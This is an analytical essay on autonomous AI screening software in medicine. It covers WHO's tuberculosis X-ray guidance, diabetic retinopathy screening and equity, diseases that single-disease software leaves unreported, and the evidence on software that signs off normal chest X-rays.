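WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports that the expert panel considered three independent evaluations for screening and three for triage. These covered CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR, the three products with a CE mark by January 2020, and the panel did not know which results belonged to which product. The evaluators set each product to detect 90% of laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers on the same X-rays. They could not pool the results because methods and populations differed too much. The ranges for software and human readers overlapped substantially, and the panel concluded that there was little difference between them.

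WHO compared the machine with experts, but it also considered who would actually read the X-rays. In many places that is a general practitioner or another health worker with no radiology training. The panel noted that these readers may be less skilled than those in the evaluations, in which case the comparison understates the software's benefit. Such a reader seems a better benchmark than either a specialist or no examination, because that is who would otherwise read the patient's X-ray.

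The panel also noted a drawback, which was that the software could not detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis. The panel had no data on how well the software could tell different diseases apart. It limited the recommendation to digital frontal X-rays and to products that perform no worse than the three it had reviewed. It was unknown whether the software would work on older film X-rays, which matters for access because many clinics in poorer countries still use film machines.

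WHO kept the recommendation, still conditional, in a 2025 guideline on tuberculosis and related conditions. A WHO policy statement from the same year endorsed six software tools, according to *A Year in Review on Tuberculosis and Non-tuberculous Mycobacteria Disease* (2026). The recommendation still does not cover children, whose disease often looks different on an X-ray.

### Where "better than nothing" is the wrong test

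The access argument is much weaker where people already attend a good service. If human screening reaches 80% of patients and detects 95% of cases, it finds 76 of every 100. Software with 87% sensitivity would have to reach 87% of patients to find as many. In a program like England's, the right comparison is with the human graders, and software that misses more disease needs some other justification, such as cost. Access can still matter in a rich country with specialist screening. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) explains that people with type 2 diabetes in Denmark get most of their care from a primary care doctor but have to visit an ophthalmologist's practice for screening. The study is testing AI in primary care partly because a single location might persuade more people to attend.

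A moral objection is that accepting the software because it is better than nothing could entrench a lower standard of care for poorer patients. Wealthier people would see a specialist who examines the whole eye, while others would get two photographs read by software, and a health system that had bought the software might feel less pressure to hire specialists. The Johns Hopkins clinics fit part of this description, since average household income in 2021 was about $63,400 among patients at the clinics with the software and $98,000 at the others.

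The patients with higher incomes were referred to specialists, but only 40% of them had an exam that year, compared with 54.5% at the clinics with the software. Because most of them didn't use the referral, it was hardly a higher standard of care. Nationally, the inequality so far runs in the other direction, because clinics serving poor, rural and minority patients have been slower to adopt the software, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which concerns a version of IDx-DR. Software also isn't always less accurate than specialists. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that in a Thai program with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, software performed comparably to review by retina specialists.

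The objection is strongest on follow-up. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (2025), the protocol for a trial in publicly funded clinics for underserved patients, notes that fewer than a third of these clinics offer eye care on site. In ACCESS, the flagged patients who did not see an eye care provider were more likely to be Black or on Medicaid, though the numbers were too small to be conclusive. The places that would gain the most from better screening attendance may therefore also be where the most flagged patients never see a specialist. A health system can answer this objection by holding the software to the same minimum accuracy everywhere and paying for the specialist appointments before screening begins.

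A third option is to photograph patients during a routine visit and send the pictures to a trained human reader. In the 1993 study by Pugh and colleagues, trained readers of photographs taken through widened pupils had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 97%. They were far more sensitive than the ophthalmologists who examined the same patients. When the pupils were not widened, sensitivity fell to 61% and specificity to 85%. An American Academy of Ophthalmology report, *Single-field fundus photography for diabetic retinopathy screening*, found sensitivities of 61% to 90% in the best studies of human readers using one photograph per eye. The upper end of that range is as good as IDx-DR's sensitivity. Much of the gain in attendance that studies credit to AI could come from having a camera in the clinic, whether a person or a machine reads the pictures.

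Wolf and colleagues considered but rejected remote human grading as the comparison for ACCESS. They argue that an examination by an eye care provider is the standard of care, that nobody has validated the remote grading networks against patients' outcomes, that quality varies widely between networks, and that such services have been hard to expand. They also cite follow-up rates of only 5–30% after remote screening. These are reasonable concerns about existing services, but the first two are hard to reconcile with the 33% and 34% that Abràmoff, a co-author of ACCESS, had earlier cited for ophthalmologists. Leigh and colleagues point out that a human grader could also give a result during the visit if one were available. Software makes this much easier to do in thousands of clinics at once, which is a strong practical argument for it. Wolf and colleagues call for future studies to compare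 the software with remote screening programs. To show how much the software itself contributes, such a study would have to put the same cameras in every clinic and vary only whether a person or the software reads the photographs.

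## What disease goes unseen when software looks for only one condition?

A person who reads retinal photographs for diabetic damage may also notice other diseases. An enlarged cup, the pale hollow in the optic disc, can be a sign of glaucoma, which gradually destroys the optic nerve. Drusen, small yellowish deposits under the retina, can be an early sign of age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages central vision. A dark patch may be a choroidal nevus, a type of mole at the back of the eye that occasionally turns into melanoma. Software that looks only for diabetic retinopathy doesn't report any of these, so an eye with glaucoma but no retinopathy should get the same negative result as a healthy eye.

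Non-target disease is disease that is visible in the image but that the software was not built to report. An accuracy study for retinopathy counts a negative result as correct when the eye has only non-target disease, so the system's sensitivity and specificity don't show how often such disease goes unreported.

Patients may take "no more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy" to mean that their eyes are healthy. Rustam, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, surveyed 100 people with diabetes at Johns Hopkins eye clinics after photographing their eyes for AEYE-DS. Only 31% thought that AI screening could replace a visit to the doctor, which suggests that most would not mistake it for a full examination. But 94% believed that doctors always remain responsible for the diagnosis, even when AI evaluates the scans. Patients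 who believe this could reasonably expect to be told about any other disease visible in the photographs. The respondents were already attending an eye clinic, so they may know better than most primary care patients what a full examination involves.

### Other disease in the same photographs

Screening programs with human readers show roughly how common non-target disease is. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network*, which covers American clinics for underserved patients, reports findings not specific to diabetes in 11.5% of 10,540 adequate exams. Retinopathy of moderate severity or worse was less common, at 7.1%. Readers suspected AMD in 5.0% of exams and saw signs of glaucoma in 2.5%. *Findings from a Statewide Teleretina Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Arkansas* reports some other eye disease in 38.1% of 645 patients.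 That count included 70 patients with suspected glaucoma and 14 with a choroidal nevus, but also 67 with cataracts and 71 with retinal damage from high blood pressure. Readers in the two programs probably differed in what they chose to record.

Anderson (2026), in *AI system shows high accuracy for diabetic retinopathy screening*, reported a similar pattern in a study of AI screening at a Belgian endocrinology clinic (Berrada and Crenier, *Scientific Reports*, February 2026). In that study, 23.5% of patients received a referral for a newly found eye abnormality, and diabetic retinopathy accounted for only 15.7% of those referrals. These percentages fit 83 referrals among the 353 patients in the main analysis, 13 of them for retinopathy. About 70 people, a fifth of the total, would then have needed a specialist for something else. A retinal specialist graded every photograph as the reference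 standard and presumably noticed these abnormalities. In a clinic that relied on the software alone, nobody would have looked for them. Anderson does not list the abnormalities, so it is unclear how many threatened sight.

Cataract is a partial exception, because a clouded lens spoils the photograph. In *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening*, a small study at a shelter in São Paulo, cloudiness made 22 of 76 eyes ungradable. A quality check that rejects such photographs works as a crude cataract test if the clinic follows up. Johns Hopkins refers patients with non-diagnostic results just as it refers those with positive ones, according to Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*. Glaucoma doesn't spoil the photograph, so a quality check won't flag it. The specialist in São Paulo suspected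 glaucoma or saw an enlarged optic cup in 24 of the 76 eyes, and found no diabetic retinopathy in any gradable eye.

### What the IDx-DR trial recorded

The pivotal trial of IDx-DR measured accuracy only for retinopathy, but the reading center also noted some other findings among the 819 people in the main analysis. Eleven people had an enlarged cup, and the software flagged 5 of them for retinopathy and gave the other 6 a negative result. Twenty-six people had drusen or atrophy of the retina's pigment layer, both of which can indicate AMD, and the software flagged 13 of them.

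Abràmoff and colleagues do not treat these negative results as failures, mainly because early detection has proven benefits for diabetic retinopathy but not, at present, for glaucoma, AMD and many other eye diseases. They therefore did not design the trial to measure accuracy for those diseases. They also argue that the numbers are small. Only about a third of people with enlarged cups have glaucoma, so the 6 negative results represent perhaps 2 missed cases. Only some of the 13 people with drusen or atrophy would have had AMD at a stage where preventive supplements are worthwhile. They describe the figures as observations only, because the confidence intervals include zero.

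The last point is reasonable for the 2 possible glaucoma cases but not for the 13 people with drusen or atrophy. They were 1.6% of the 819 people, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 2.7% by a standard calculation. At the trial's rates, screening 100,000 people would leave about 1,600 with drusen or atrophy and 700 with an enlarged cup unflagged. The lack of proven benefit is a much better reason not to demand that a retinopathy test also find glaucoma, but it does not excuse a clinic that lets patients believe the test has checked for it.

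### Useful mistakes

The software flagged about half of the people with these other findings, compared with 29% of everyone in the analysis. Some of those flagged may also have had retinopathy, or the software may have mistaken one type of damage for another. The second possibility has led some researchers to ask whether false positives could be useful.

Martin, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular biomarkers*, ran three commercial algorithms on photographs of 433 patients at an Australian clinic for hard-to-control high blood pressure. At least one algorithm reported diabetic retinopathy in 29 people who did not have diabetes. Two retinal specialists examined those 29 photographs, and in 28 of them found something that called for treatment or a change in lifestyle. Twenty-one showed damage from high blood pressure, 5 showed a blocked retinal vein and 4 showed macular degeneration. The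 algorithm built only for diabetic retinopathy had flagged 24 of the 29, while the one built for two diseases had flagged 13 and the one built for three had flagged 8.

A clinic cannot rely on false positives to catch other diseases. The specialists graded only the false positives, so the study does not show how much other disease the algorithms missed. The patients all came from a clinic where retinal damage from high blood pressure is common, and that damage looks a lot like diabetic damage, with bleeding and fatty deposits. Glaucoma was not among the findings in the 29 photographs. It can also cause bleeding around the optic disc, but its main sign is a change in the disc's shape. The algorithm whose false positives caught the most other disease also raises many false alarms. In an earlier test, it flagged 17 of 193 images, and only 2 of those 17 showed referable diabetic retinopathy.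 A developer who reduces such errors will probably lose some of the accidental catches too.

In *AI in the Shadows*, a study of 98 cancer patients, software reported diabetic retinopathy in 10, but 8 of those had retinal bleeding and other damage caused by leukemia. A New Zealand system called THEIA flagged three patients with a blocked retinal vein as having significant retinopathy. But *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy* says the system's main limitation is that it can't reliably identify glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration.

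### The rest of the chest X-ray

Tuberculosis software, which WHO allows screening programs to use in place of human readers, can also leave other diseases unreported. A chest X-ray shows the heart as well as the lungs, and tuberculosis is often not the most common disease visible. *'If not TB, what could it be?'* describes an expert review of 1,123 X-rays that readers in Kenya's 2016 tuberculosis survey had classified as abnormal. The experts saw an enlarged heart on 23.1% of them and active tuberculosis on 3.6%.

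A high tuberculosis score can lead to the discovery of another disease, as a false positive in eye screening can. In *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, Ngosa, Moonga and colleagues (2023) studied 525 people in Zambia and South Africa who had high scores but no tuberculosis in laboratory tests. Two radiologists agreed that 46.7% of these people's X-rays showed another abnormality, including an enlarged heart in 5% and a mass or nodule in 2.1%. But only 1,873 of the 49,047 people whose X-rays were scored in the survey had high scores, and the study did not examine the others' X-rays.

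In *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, Sebastian, Olaru and colleagues (2024) ran three commercial products on 517 abnormal X-rays from German patients with conditions such as lung cancer and heart failure, none of whom had tuberculosis. Each product gives a tuberculosis result and can also flag an X-ray as generally abnormal.

| | INSIGHT CXR | qXR | DrAID |
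|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as abnormal in any way | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Flagged as possible tuberculosis | 24% | 29% | 2% |
| Called normal, of 59 with lung cancer or metastases | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Enlarged hearts identified as such | 55% | 47% | 51% |

Sebastian and colleagues conclude that the results ease ethical concerns about missing other diseases. That is true only if a program uses the general flag and somebody acts on it. A program that acted on the tuberculosis result alone would have cleared between 71% and 98% of these X-rays. The general flag may also be less useful than it looks. The study included no normal X-rays, so software that called every image abnormal would have scored 100%.

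Software that looks only for tuberculosis can falsely reassure a patient who has another disease. *Incidental radiological findings during clinical tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa* (Glaser, Bosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 59-year-old woman with a cough and chest pain. The software scored her X-ray at about 16, well below the threshold of 28 for further tuberculosis tests. A radiologist in Switzerland, who was reading the X-rays for the study, saw what was probably an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein in her lung, which can lead to a stroke or a brain abscess. Nobody would have known about it if only the software had read the X-ray. Even the radiologist's finding may not have reached her. In a later interview, she remembered only that she did not have tuberculosis or COVID-19, and she had sought no further treatment because the cough had subsided.

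### What can a clinic do?

The simplest remedy is a plainly worded result. It could say that the test checked only for diabetic retinopathy, not for glaucoma, macular degeneration or tumors, and that the patient still needs a full eye examination. Rustam and colleagues recommend explaining the safeguards and the continuing role of clinicians, but they did not test whether an explanation changes what patients believe. People may remember only the answer to the question they came with, as the case of the woman in Lesotho suggests.

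A periodic full examination is medically the best safeguard, since an eye specialist can measure eye pressure, test the field of vision and examine the retina through widened pupils. But many of the people autonomous screening is meant to reach don't go to eye specialists, and even a specific warning brings in only some of them. In a Slovenian screening program, *Relative Importance of Glaucoma-Referral Indicators in Retinal Images* found possible signs of glaucoma in 209 patients, about a tenth of those with usable photographs, and 61.7% of the 209 attended the eye examination scheduled for them. General advice to everyone with a negative result would probably bring in a smaller share.

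A clinic could estimate how much other disease it leaves unreported by having a specialist review a sample of negative results, but this would help few patients directly. If 115 of 1,000 people with negative results have other findings, as in the statewide American program, a specialist who reviews a random tenth of the results will see about 12 of those people. The other 103 or so will still receive only a negative result. The clinic could use the sample to decide which patients, such as older ones, should have every photograph reviewed.

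### Software for several diseases

Another remedy is to make the software look for more than one condition. Font, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening*, tested a system that combines five neural networks. Four each look for one condition (diabetic retinopathy, AMD, signs of glaucoma or a nevus), and the fifth looks for any abnormality, including diseases that have no network of their own. Each network processes the photograph separately, and the system calls the photograph abnormal if any result is positive.

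The test used 5,918 photographs from workplace health checks in Spain. The combined system had a sensitivity of 92.9% for any abnormality and a specificity of 86.8%, but the glaucoma network on its own had a sensitivity of 53.6%. The other networks flagged some of the cases it missed, so the combined system caught 75 of the 107 photographs with signs of glaucoma (70%).

The 92.9% is also higher than should be expected in a similar workplace program. AMD and diabetic retinopathy were so rare among the employees that Font and colleagues added 534 photographs of those diseases from elsewhere. The system detected nearly all cases of both, but the published counts give a sensitivity of only 78% (239 of 307) for signs of glaucoma, nevi and other abnormalities, which made up almost all the disease in the original group. About 5.4% of the original photographs were abnormal, so among 1,000 such photographs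 the system would find about 42 of the 54 abnormal ones and raise about 125 false alarms.

Glaucoma is hard for both clinicians and software to detect in a photograph. *Application effect of an artificial intelligence-based fundus screening system* reports a sensitivity of 65.5% for glaucoma with another multi-disease system. Many of the missed patients either had an early stage of a type of glaucoma that had not yet changed the back of the eye, or had an optic nerve that looked fairly normal after surgery. An optic disc with early damage can look normal, and people can lose part of their field of vision before the damage is obvious.

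More recent figures are much higher. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) describes an Indian system that runs offline on a smartphone-based camera. Its sensitivity was 98.2% for glaucoma, 88.9% for AMD and 84.6% for diabetic retinopathy, with specificities of 97.5% or more. The software has probably improved since 2022, but this test was also easier. The 193 participants had one of the three diseases or a normal retina, all had their pupils widened, and the study excluded ungradable photographs. Ophthalmologists set the reference standard by reading photographs, so glaucoma that leaves no visible sign could not count as missed. Because sensitivity was lower for diabetic retinopathy, a clinic that chose this system for its glaucoma results might miss more of the disease it set out to find.

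*Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* used a better reference standard, a specialist's diagnosis after a full glaucoma examination. Sensitivity was 91.4% and specificity 94.1%. However, 75 of the 129 patients with definite glaucoma had an advanced form, and three-quarters of all participants had definite or suspected disease. In a diabetic screening program where 25 of every 1,000 people have signs of glaucoma, the same accuracy would produce about 23 correct referrals and 57 false alarms per 1,000 people screened.

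Some multi-disease products are already on sale. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* reports that EyeArt has a European CE mark for diabetic retinopathy, AMD and glaucomatous nerve damage, but its American authorization covers only diabetic retinopathy. Martin and colleagues doubt that developers can cover every disease by adding them one at a time, because there are too few images of rare diseases to train on. They favor software that learns what normal eyes look like and flags anything unusual. The fifth network in the Spanish system does roughly this, but on its own it detected only about half of the nevi and other unclassified abnormalities.

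### A human reader or no examination?

Single-disease software clearly misses disease that a human reader could notice, although human readers are not dependable either. The two radiologists in the study by Ngosa and colleagues, each with about 20 years of experience, agreed only 63% of the time on whether an X-ray showed a non-tuberculosis abnormality. Chance alone would have produced 55% agreement.

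Compared with no examination, software that checks only for retinopathy does little harm. Suppose that 25 of 1,000 people with diabetes have signs of glaucoma and that 10 of the 25 already see an eye specialist. The other 15 lose nothing if the software doesn't check for glaucoma, and a few may benefit, because a positive result for retinopathy leads to a full examination. But a negative result could harm some of the 10, say 2, if it led them to stop seeing the specialist. None of these studies measured how often that happens, so it is unclear whether false reassurance is a real harm or mostly a theoretical one.

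It is also uncertain how much patients benefit when someone finds the extra disease. An analysis of Auckland's screening records, cited in the THEIA study, concluded that only severe damage from high blood pressure, blocked retinal veins and age-related macular degeneration (AMD) were important enough to justify systematic detection during diabetic eye screening; glaucoma was not among them. Abràmoff and colleagues wrote in 2018 that early detection of AMD had no established benefit, but *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms*, which tested a newer five-disease system, cites reports that screening people aged 40 and over every five years could reduce blindness from AMD by more than 40%.

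The benefit of finding other diseases also depends on whether treatment is available. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* describes a Nigerian program that used software to look for heart and lung disease as well as tuberculosis. The software flagged 3,166 of 9,585 people's X-rays as abnormal, and the program classified 1,336 people as possible tuberculosis cases. At least 1,830 people therefore had an abnormal X-ray but no suspected tuberculosis. The program ran in rural areas where tuberculosis services exist but access to care for heart and chronic lung disease is limited.

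## Can software sign off normal chest X-rays?

To report a chest X-ray as normal, software has to rule out every finding that matters, including those in the heart and bones. Software that looks only for tuberculosis, for example, can clear an X-ray that shows lung cancer. Hospitals are interested in automating these reports because they take so many chest X-rays, which make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). In Britain, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. The proposed remedy is to let software report the clearly normal X-rays without a clinician's review.

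### What counts as normal?

Nash and colleagues found no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. The strictest definition requires that the X-ray show nothing unusual, not even an old scar or a harmless variation in anatomy. A looser one allows findings that a doctor wouldn't act on. Many older patients' X-rays fail the strict definition because they show wear in the spine or calcium in the aorta.

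A Dutch study shows how much the definition of "normal" matters. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,670 X-rays taken at two hospitals over two weeks in 2016. Three chest radiologists set the reference standard by sorting the X-rays into five groups: normal, clinically irrelevant findings (such as a medical device), relevant findings (such as an enlarged heart), urgent findings (such as a mass) and critical findings (such as a collapsed lung).

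The software was a version of INSIGHT CXR, one of the products that WHO evaluated for tuberculosis screening. It scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100 but has no score for "normal". The researchers therefore subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 and treated an X-ray as normal if the result was above a threshold. At a cautious threshold, the software classed 314 X-rays as normal. The table shows the software's accuracy, calculated from the published counts, under three definitions of "abnormal".

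| What counts as abnormal | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 60 of 1,191 | 95.0% | 53.0% |
| Relevant, urgent or critical findings | 15 of 859 | 98.3% | 36.9% |
| Urgent or critical findings | 4 of 520 | 99.2% | 27.0% |

All three rows describe the same software clearing the same 314 X-rays. Schalekamp and colleagues pair the 99% sensitivity for urgent and critical findings with the 53% specificity for completely normal X-rays. That combination leaves out the 671 X-rays with lesser findings, so it makes the software look better than any single row does.

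One of the four urgent findings the software missed was a mass at the root of the left lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The other three were less worrying: a lymph node that earlier and later scans showed to be harmless, possible minor scarring from old tuberculosis, and a small shadow that no CT scan confirmed. The software may have missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. More generally, software that defines "normal" as a low score on a list of abnormalities can miss a disease that isn't on the list, because the disease may not raise any of the scores. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same X-rays they tested it on, so the software might do worse at another hospital.

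An X-ray report that correctly says "normal" may still be incomplete. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the referral can recommend the scan, but software that analyzes only the image has no access to the patient's history or symptoms.

### ChestLink

In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit's ChestLink became the first product with a CE mark for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It is in class IIb, the second-highest risk class, while the version of INSIGHT CXR in the Dutch study was in class IIa. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* calls ChestLink the first approved imaging software to make diagnoses autonomously, although the FDA had authorized IDx-DR four years earlier.

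ChestLink analyzes the frontal and side X-rays but does not compare them with the patient's earlier X-rays. It writes a normal report for each case it classifies as "high confidence normal" and passes all other cases to a radiologist. On request, it can also send the radiologist a draft report or a heat map of suspicious areas.

A hospital starts using ChestLink in three stages. The software first processes the hospital's old X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate what share it could sign off. It then produces reports on new X-rays, which the hospital's radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check. In the third stage, it reports by itself, with periodic audits and a dashboard that lists the cases it has signed off.

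A test of a related product suggests why ChestLink needs its "high confidence" requirement. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* examined ChestEye, Oxipit's software for detecting individual findings, in 1,470 patients. ChestEye reported no heart or lung findings in 93 of the 263 patients who had some. A hospital could not let software with that error rate report X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink's requirement is meant to prevent such misses, but it also leaves most normal X-rays for the radiologist.

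### The Danish studies

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured both sides of that trade-off in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. They ran ChestLink on X-rays taken of 1,529 patients at four hospitals around Copenhagen in January 2020. Two chest radiologists labeled each X-ray without knowing the software's result, and a third settled disagreements. The study used the strict definition, so even a trivial finding made an X-ray abnormal.

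The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with a critical abnormality (99.8%). It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, a specificity of 28%. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the X-rays. Among outpatients, who are more often healthy, the share was 11.6%.

The one critical miss was a very faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. A CT scan five hours later showed it clearly. The other nine misses were minor, such as an extra rib and slight wear in the spine, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). The radiologist's original report had also called the pneumonia case and at least four of the minor ones normal, so a human reading would not have prevented those errors.

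The hospitals' own radiology reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The first figure is unfair to the radiologists, who may see a worn spine and reasonably leave it out of the report. The missed critical cases, 39 of 597, are more serious. But the software achieved its high sensitivity by flagging 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays, and a radiologist who flagged that many would also miss very few abnormal ones.

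The group's next study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), made a fairer comparison. It used X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, also from January 2020, so the two groups of patients probably overlap. The software this time was Annalise Enterprise CXR, which checks for 124 findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. The researchers treated 39 findings as unremarkable, and the manufacturer combined the scores for the other 85 into one, a use of the product that no regulator had authorized. Under this looser definition of unremarkable, two chest radiologists labeled 730 X-rays (37.2%) as unremarkable.

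| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% nearly doubled the number of X-rays it cleared, but it also missed about 11 more of the 1,231 remarkable X-rays. Lowering sensitivity further to 98.0% led to about 12 more misses and a much smaller increase in cleared X-rays. At 98.0%, the software could have cleared about a fifth of all the X-rays.

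When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiology reports, 87.2%, it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the reports did, but its mistakes were worse. A chest radiologist graded the seriousness of each mistake without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. Critical misses, which would make a radiologist phone the referring doctor or insist on follow-up, occurred at a rate of 2.2% for the software and 1.1% for the reports (Gotkine, 2024, *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs*).

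Plesner says this is because radiologists take the patient's circumstances into account and the software doesn't. In one case, a 67-year-old woman had a tumor that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The software missed the tumor at the 98.0% setting but not at the two stricter settings. The radiologists also missed things the software found, such as enlarged lymph nodes in a 30-year-old woman.

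This software has to miss fewer abnormal X-rays than a radiologist to do no more harm, so matching a radiologist's sensitivity is too low a standard. It did miss fewer at all three settings in the table, with fewer critical misses than the radiology reports, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). But both Danish studies used stored X-rays, and Plesner called for a prospective test before hospitals adopt the method widely.

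### How much work would it remove?

Nash and colleagues report that software set to a sensitivity above 99% has had a specificity of 28% to 67%. ChestLink scored 28% in the 2023 Danish study, and INSIGHT CXR scored 67% in a prospective study of 20,944 X-rays at a general hospital in Singapore (Sridharan and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose a hospital and a checkup clinic each take 1,000 chest X-rays, and 400 of the hospital's and 900 of the clinic's are normal. The software's sensitivity is 99% in both places.

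| | Hospital, 28% specificity | Hospital, 67% specificity | Clinic, 28% specificity | Clinic, 67% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 112 | 268 | 252 | 603 |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| X-rays left for the radiologist | 882 | 726 | 747 | 396 |
| Share of those left that are normal | 33% | 18% | 87% | 75% |

In the hospital, the software removes between 12% and 27% of the work. At the lower specificity, about one in 20 of the X-rays it clears is abnormal. The clinic benefits much more because more of its X-rays are normal, which leaves fewer abnormal ones to miss. There, the software clears up to 60% of X-rays with a single miss.

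The hospital's radiologists might also have missed some of the six abnormal X-rays that the software misses. If they miss 12.8% of abnormal X-rays, as the Danish reports did in the 2024 study, they already miss 77 of the 600. Removing the radiologist from the cleared cases would leave the total at 77 if the software's six are all among those, and raise it to 83 if none are.

The column with 67% specificity may be too optimistic. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, recalculated the Singapore results and got a specificity of 69.1% but a sensitivity of 97.6%. The software had called 5,989 X-rays normal, 299 of which were abnormal. At 97.6% sensitivity, the software would miss 14 abnormal X-rays at the hospital in the example instead of 6. The two accounts may differ because they define "abnormal" differently. Radiologists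 in Singapore still reported on the X-rays, on average nearly 14 hours after the software produced its results. That gap indicates how much sooner a patient might get an answer, but it doesn't measure what happens when nobody checks the software's results.

*Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, which covered 14,057 outpatient X-rays, gives some support to the clinic columns. About 71% of the X-rays showed nothing that needed action, and the software correctly cleared 29.1% of these, or 20.6% of all the X-rays. It missed abnormalities on 0.3% of all the X-rays and significant ones on 0.06%, or about eight patients, but none of the misses was critical.

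Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, including the 2023 Danish study and the ones from the Netherlands and Singapore, and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 94.8%. They concluded that the software is ready for clinical use, although they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The pooled specificity is a poor guide for a hospital because its confidence interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, and the specificity in the hospital studies alone was about 70%.

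Two screening studies in the review reported a specificity of 100%. One was the reviewers' own study of 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow, in which the software cleared 54.8% and reportedly raised no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays. That would be very unusual for software set to miss almost no abnormal X-rays, and it raises doubts about how independent the reference standard was. In the other study, from India, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. Its negative predictive value was still 99.9% because so few of the X-rays were abnormal.

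The review also lists the shares of X-rays cleared in the Danish and Dutch studies as 28% and 53%, but those are shares of the *normal* X-rays. The software cleared about 9% and 19% of all X-rays. The two measures are easy to confuse. *A holistic approach to implementing artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a department where software could automate about 20% of normal chest X-rays, which is about 9% of all its chest X-rays because only about 45% of them are normal.

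The time saved is smaller still because, as Schalekamp and colleagues point out, normal X-rays are usually the quickest to read. Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day and spends three to four minutes on each, according to a case study by Oxipit. If ChestLink signed off 15–20% of them, as the case study projects, it would save radiologists 36 to 80 minutes a day, or less if normal X-rays take under three minutes each.

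### Where ChestLink is in use

Oxipit says ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before its certification, with no clinically relevant errors at the pilot hospitals. Oxipit does not explain in its announcement how it looked for errors or which ones it considered clinically relevant.

Researchers at University Hospital Birmingham in England got a less perfect result when they compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 chest X-rays. They used a separate program to sort the reports into normal and abnormal. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the software cleared 9,821 X-rays, or 26.5% of those the clinicians considered normal. It also called 426 X-rays normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, though these may be among the 9,821. Fifteen of the disagreements were clinically significant. At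 that rate, 500,000 X-rays would produce about 90 significant errors, although the pilot hospitals may have had healthier patients.

These figures imply a sensitivity of about 99.1%, the same as in Denmark. This agreement between two separate groups is better evidence than anything the company has announced. The Birmingham study judged the software against clinicians' reports, so it could not count disease that both the clinician and the software missed. A Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays found a higher sensitivity, 99.8%, with a specificity of 36.4%. But its experts reviewed only cases where the software and the original report disagreed. Schalekamp and colleagues note that this biased the result in the software's favor.

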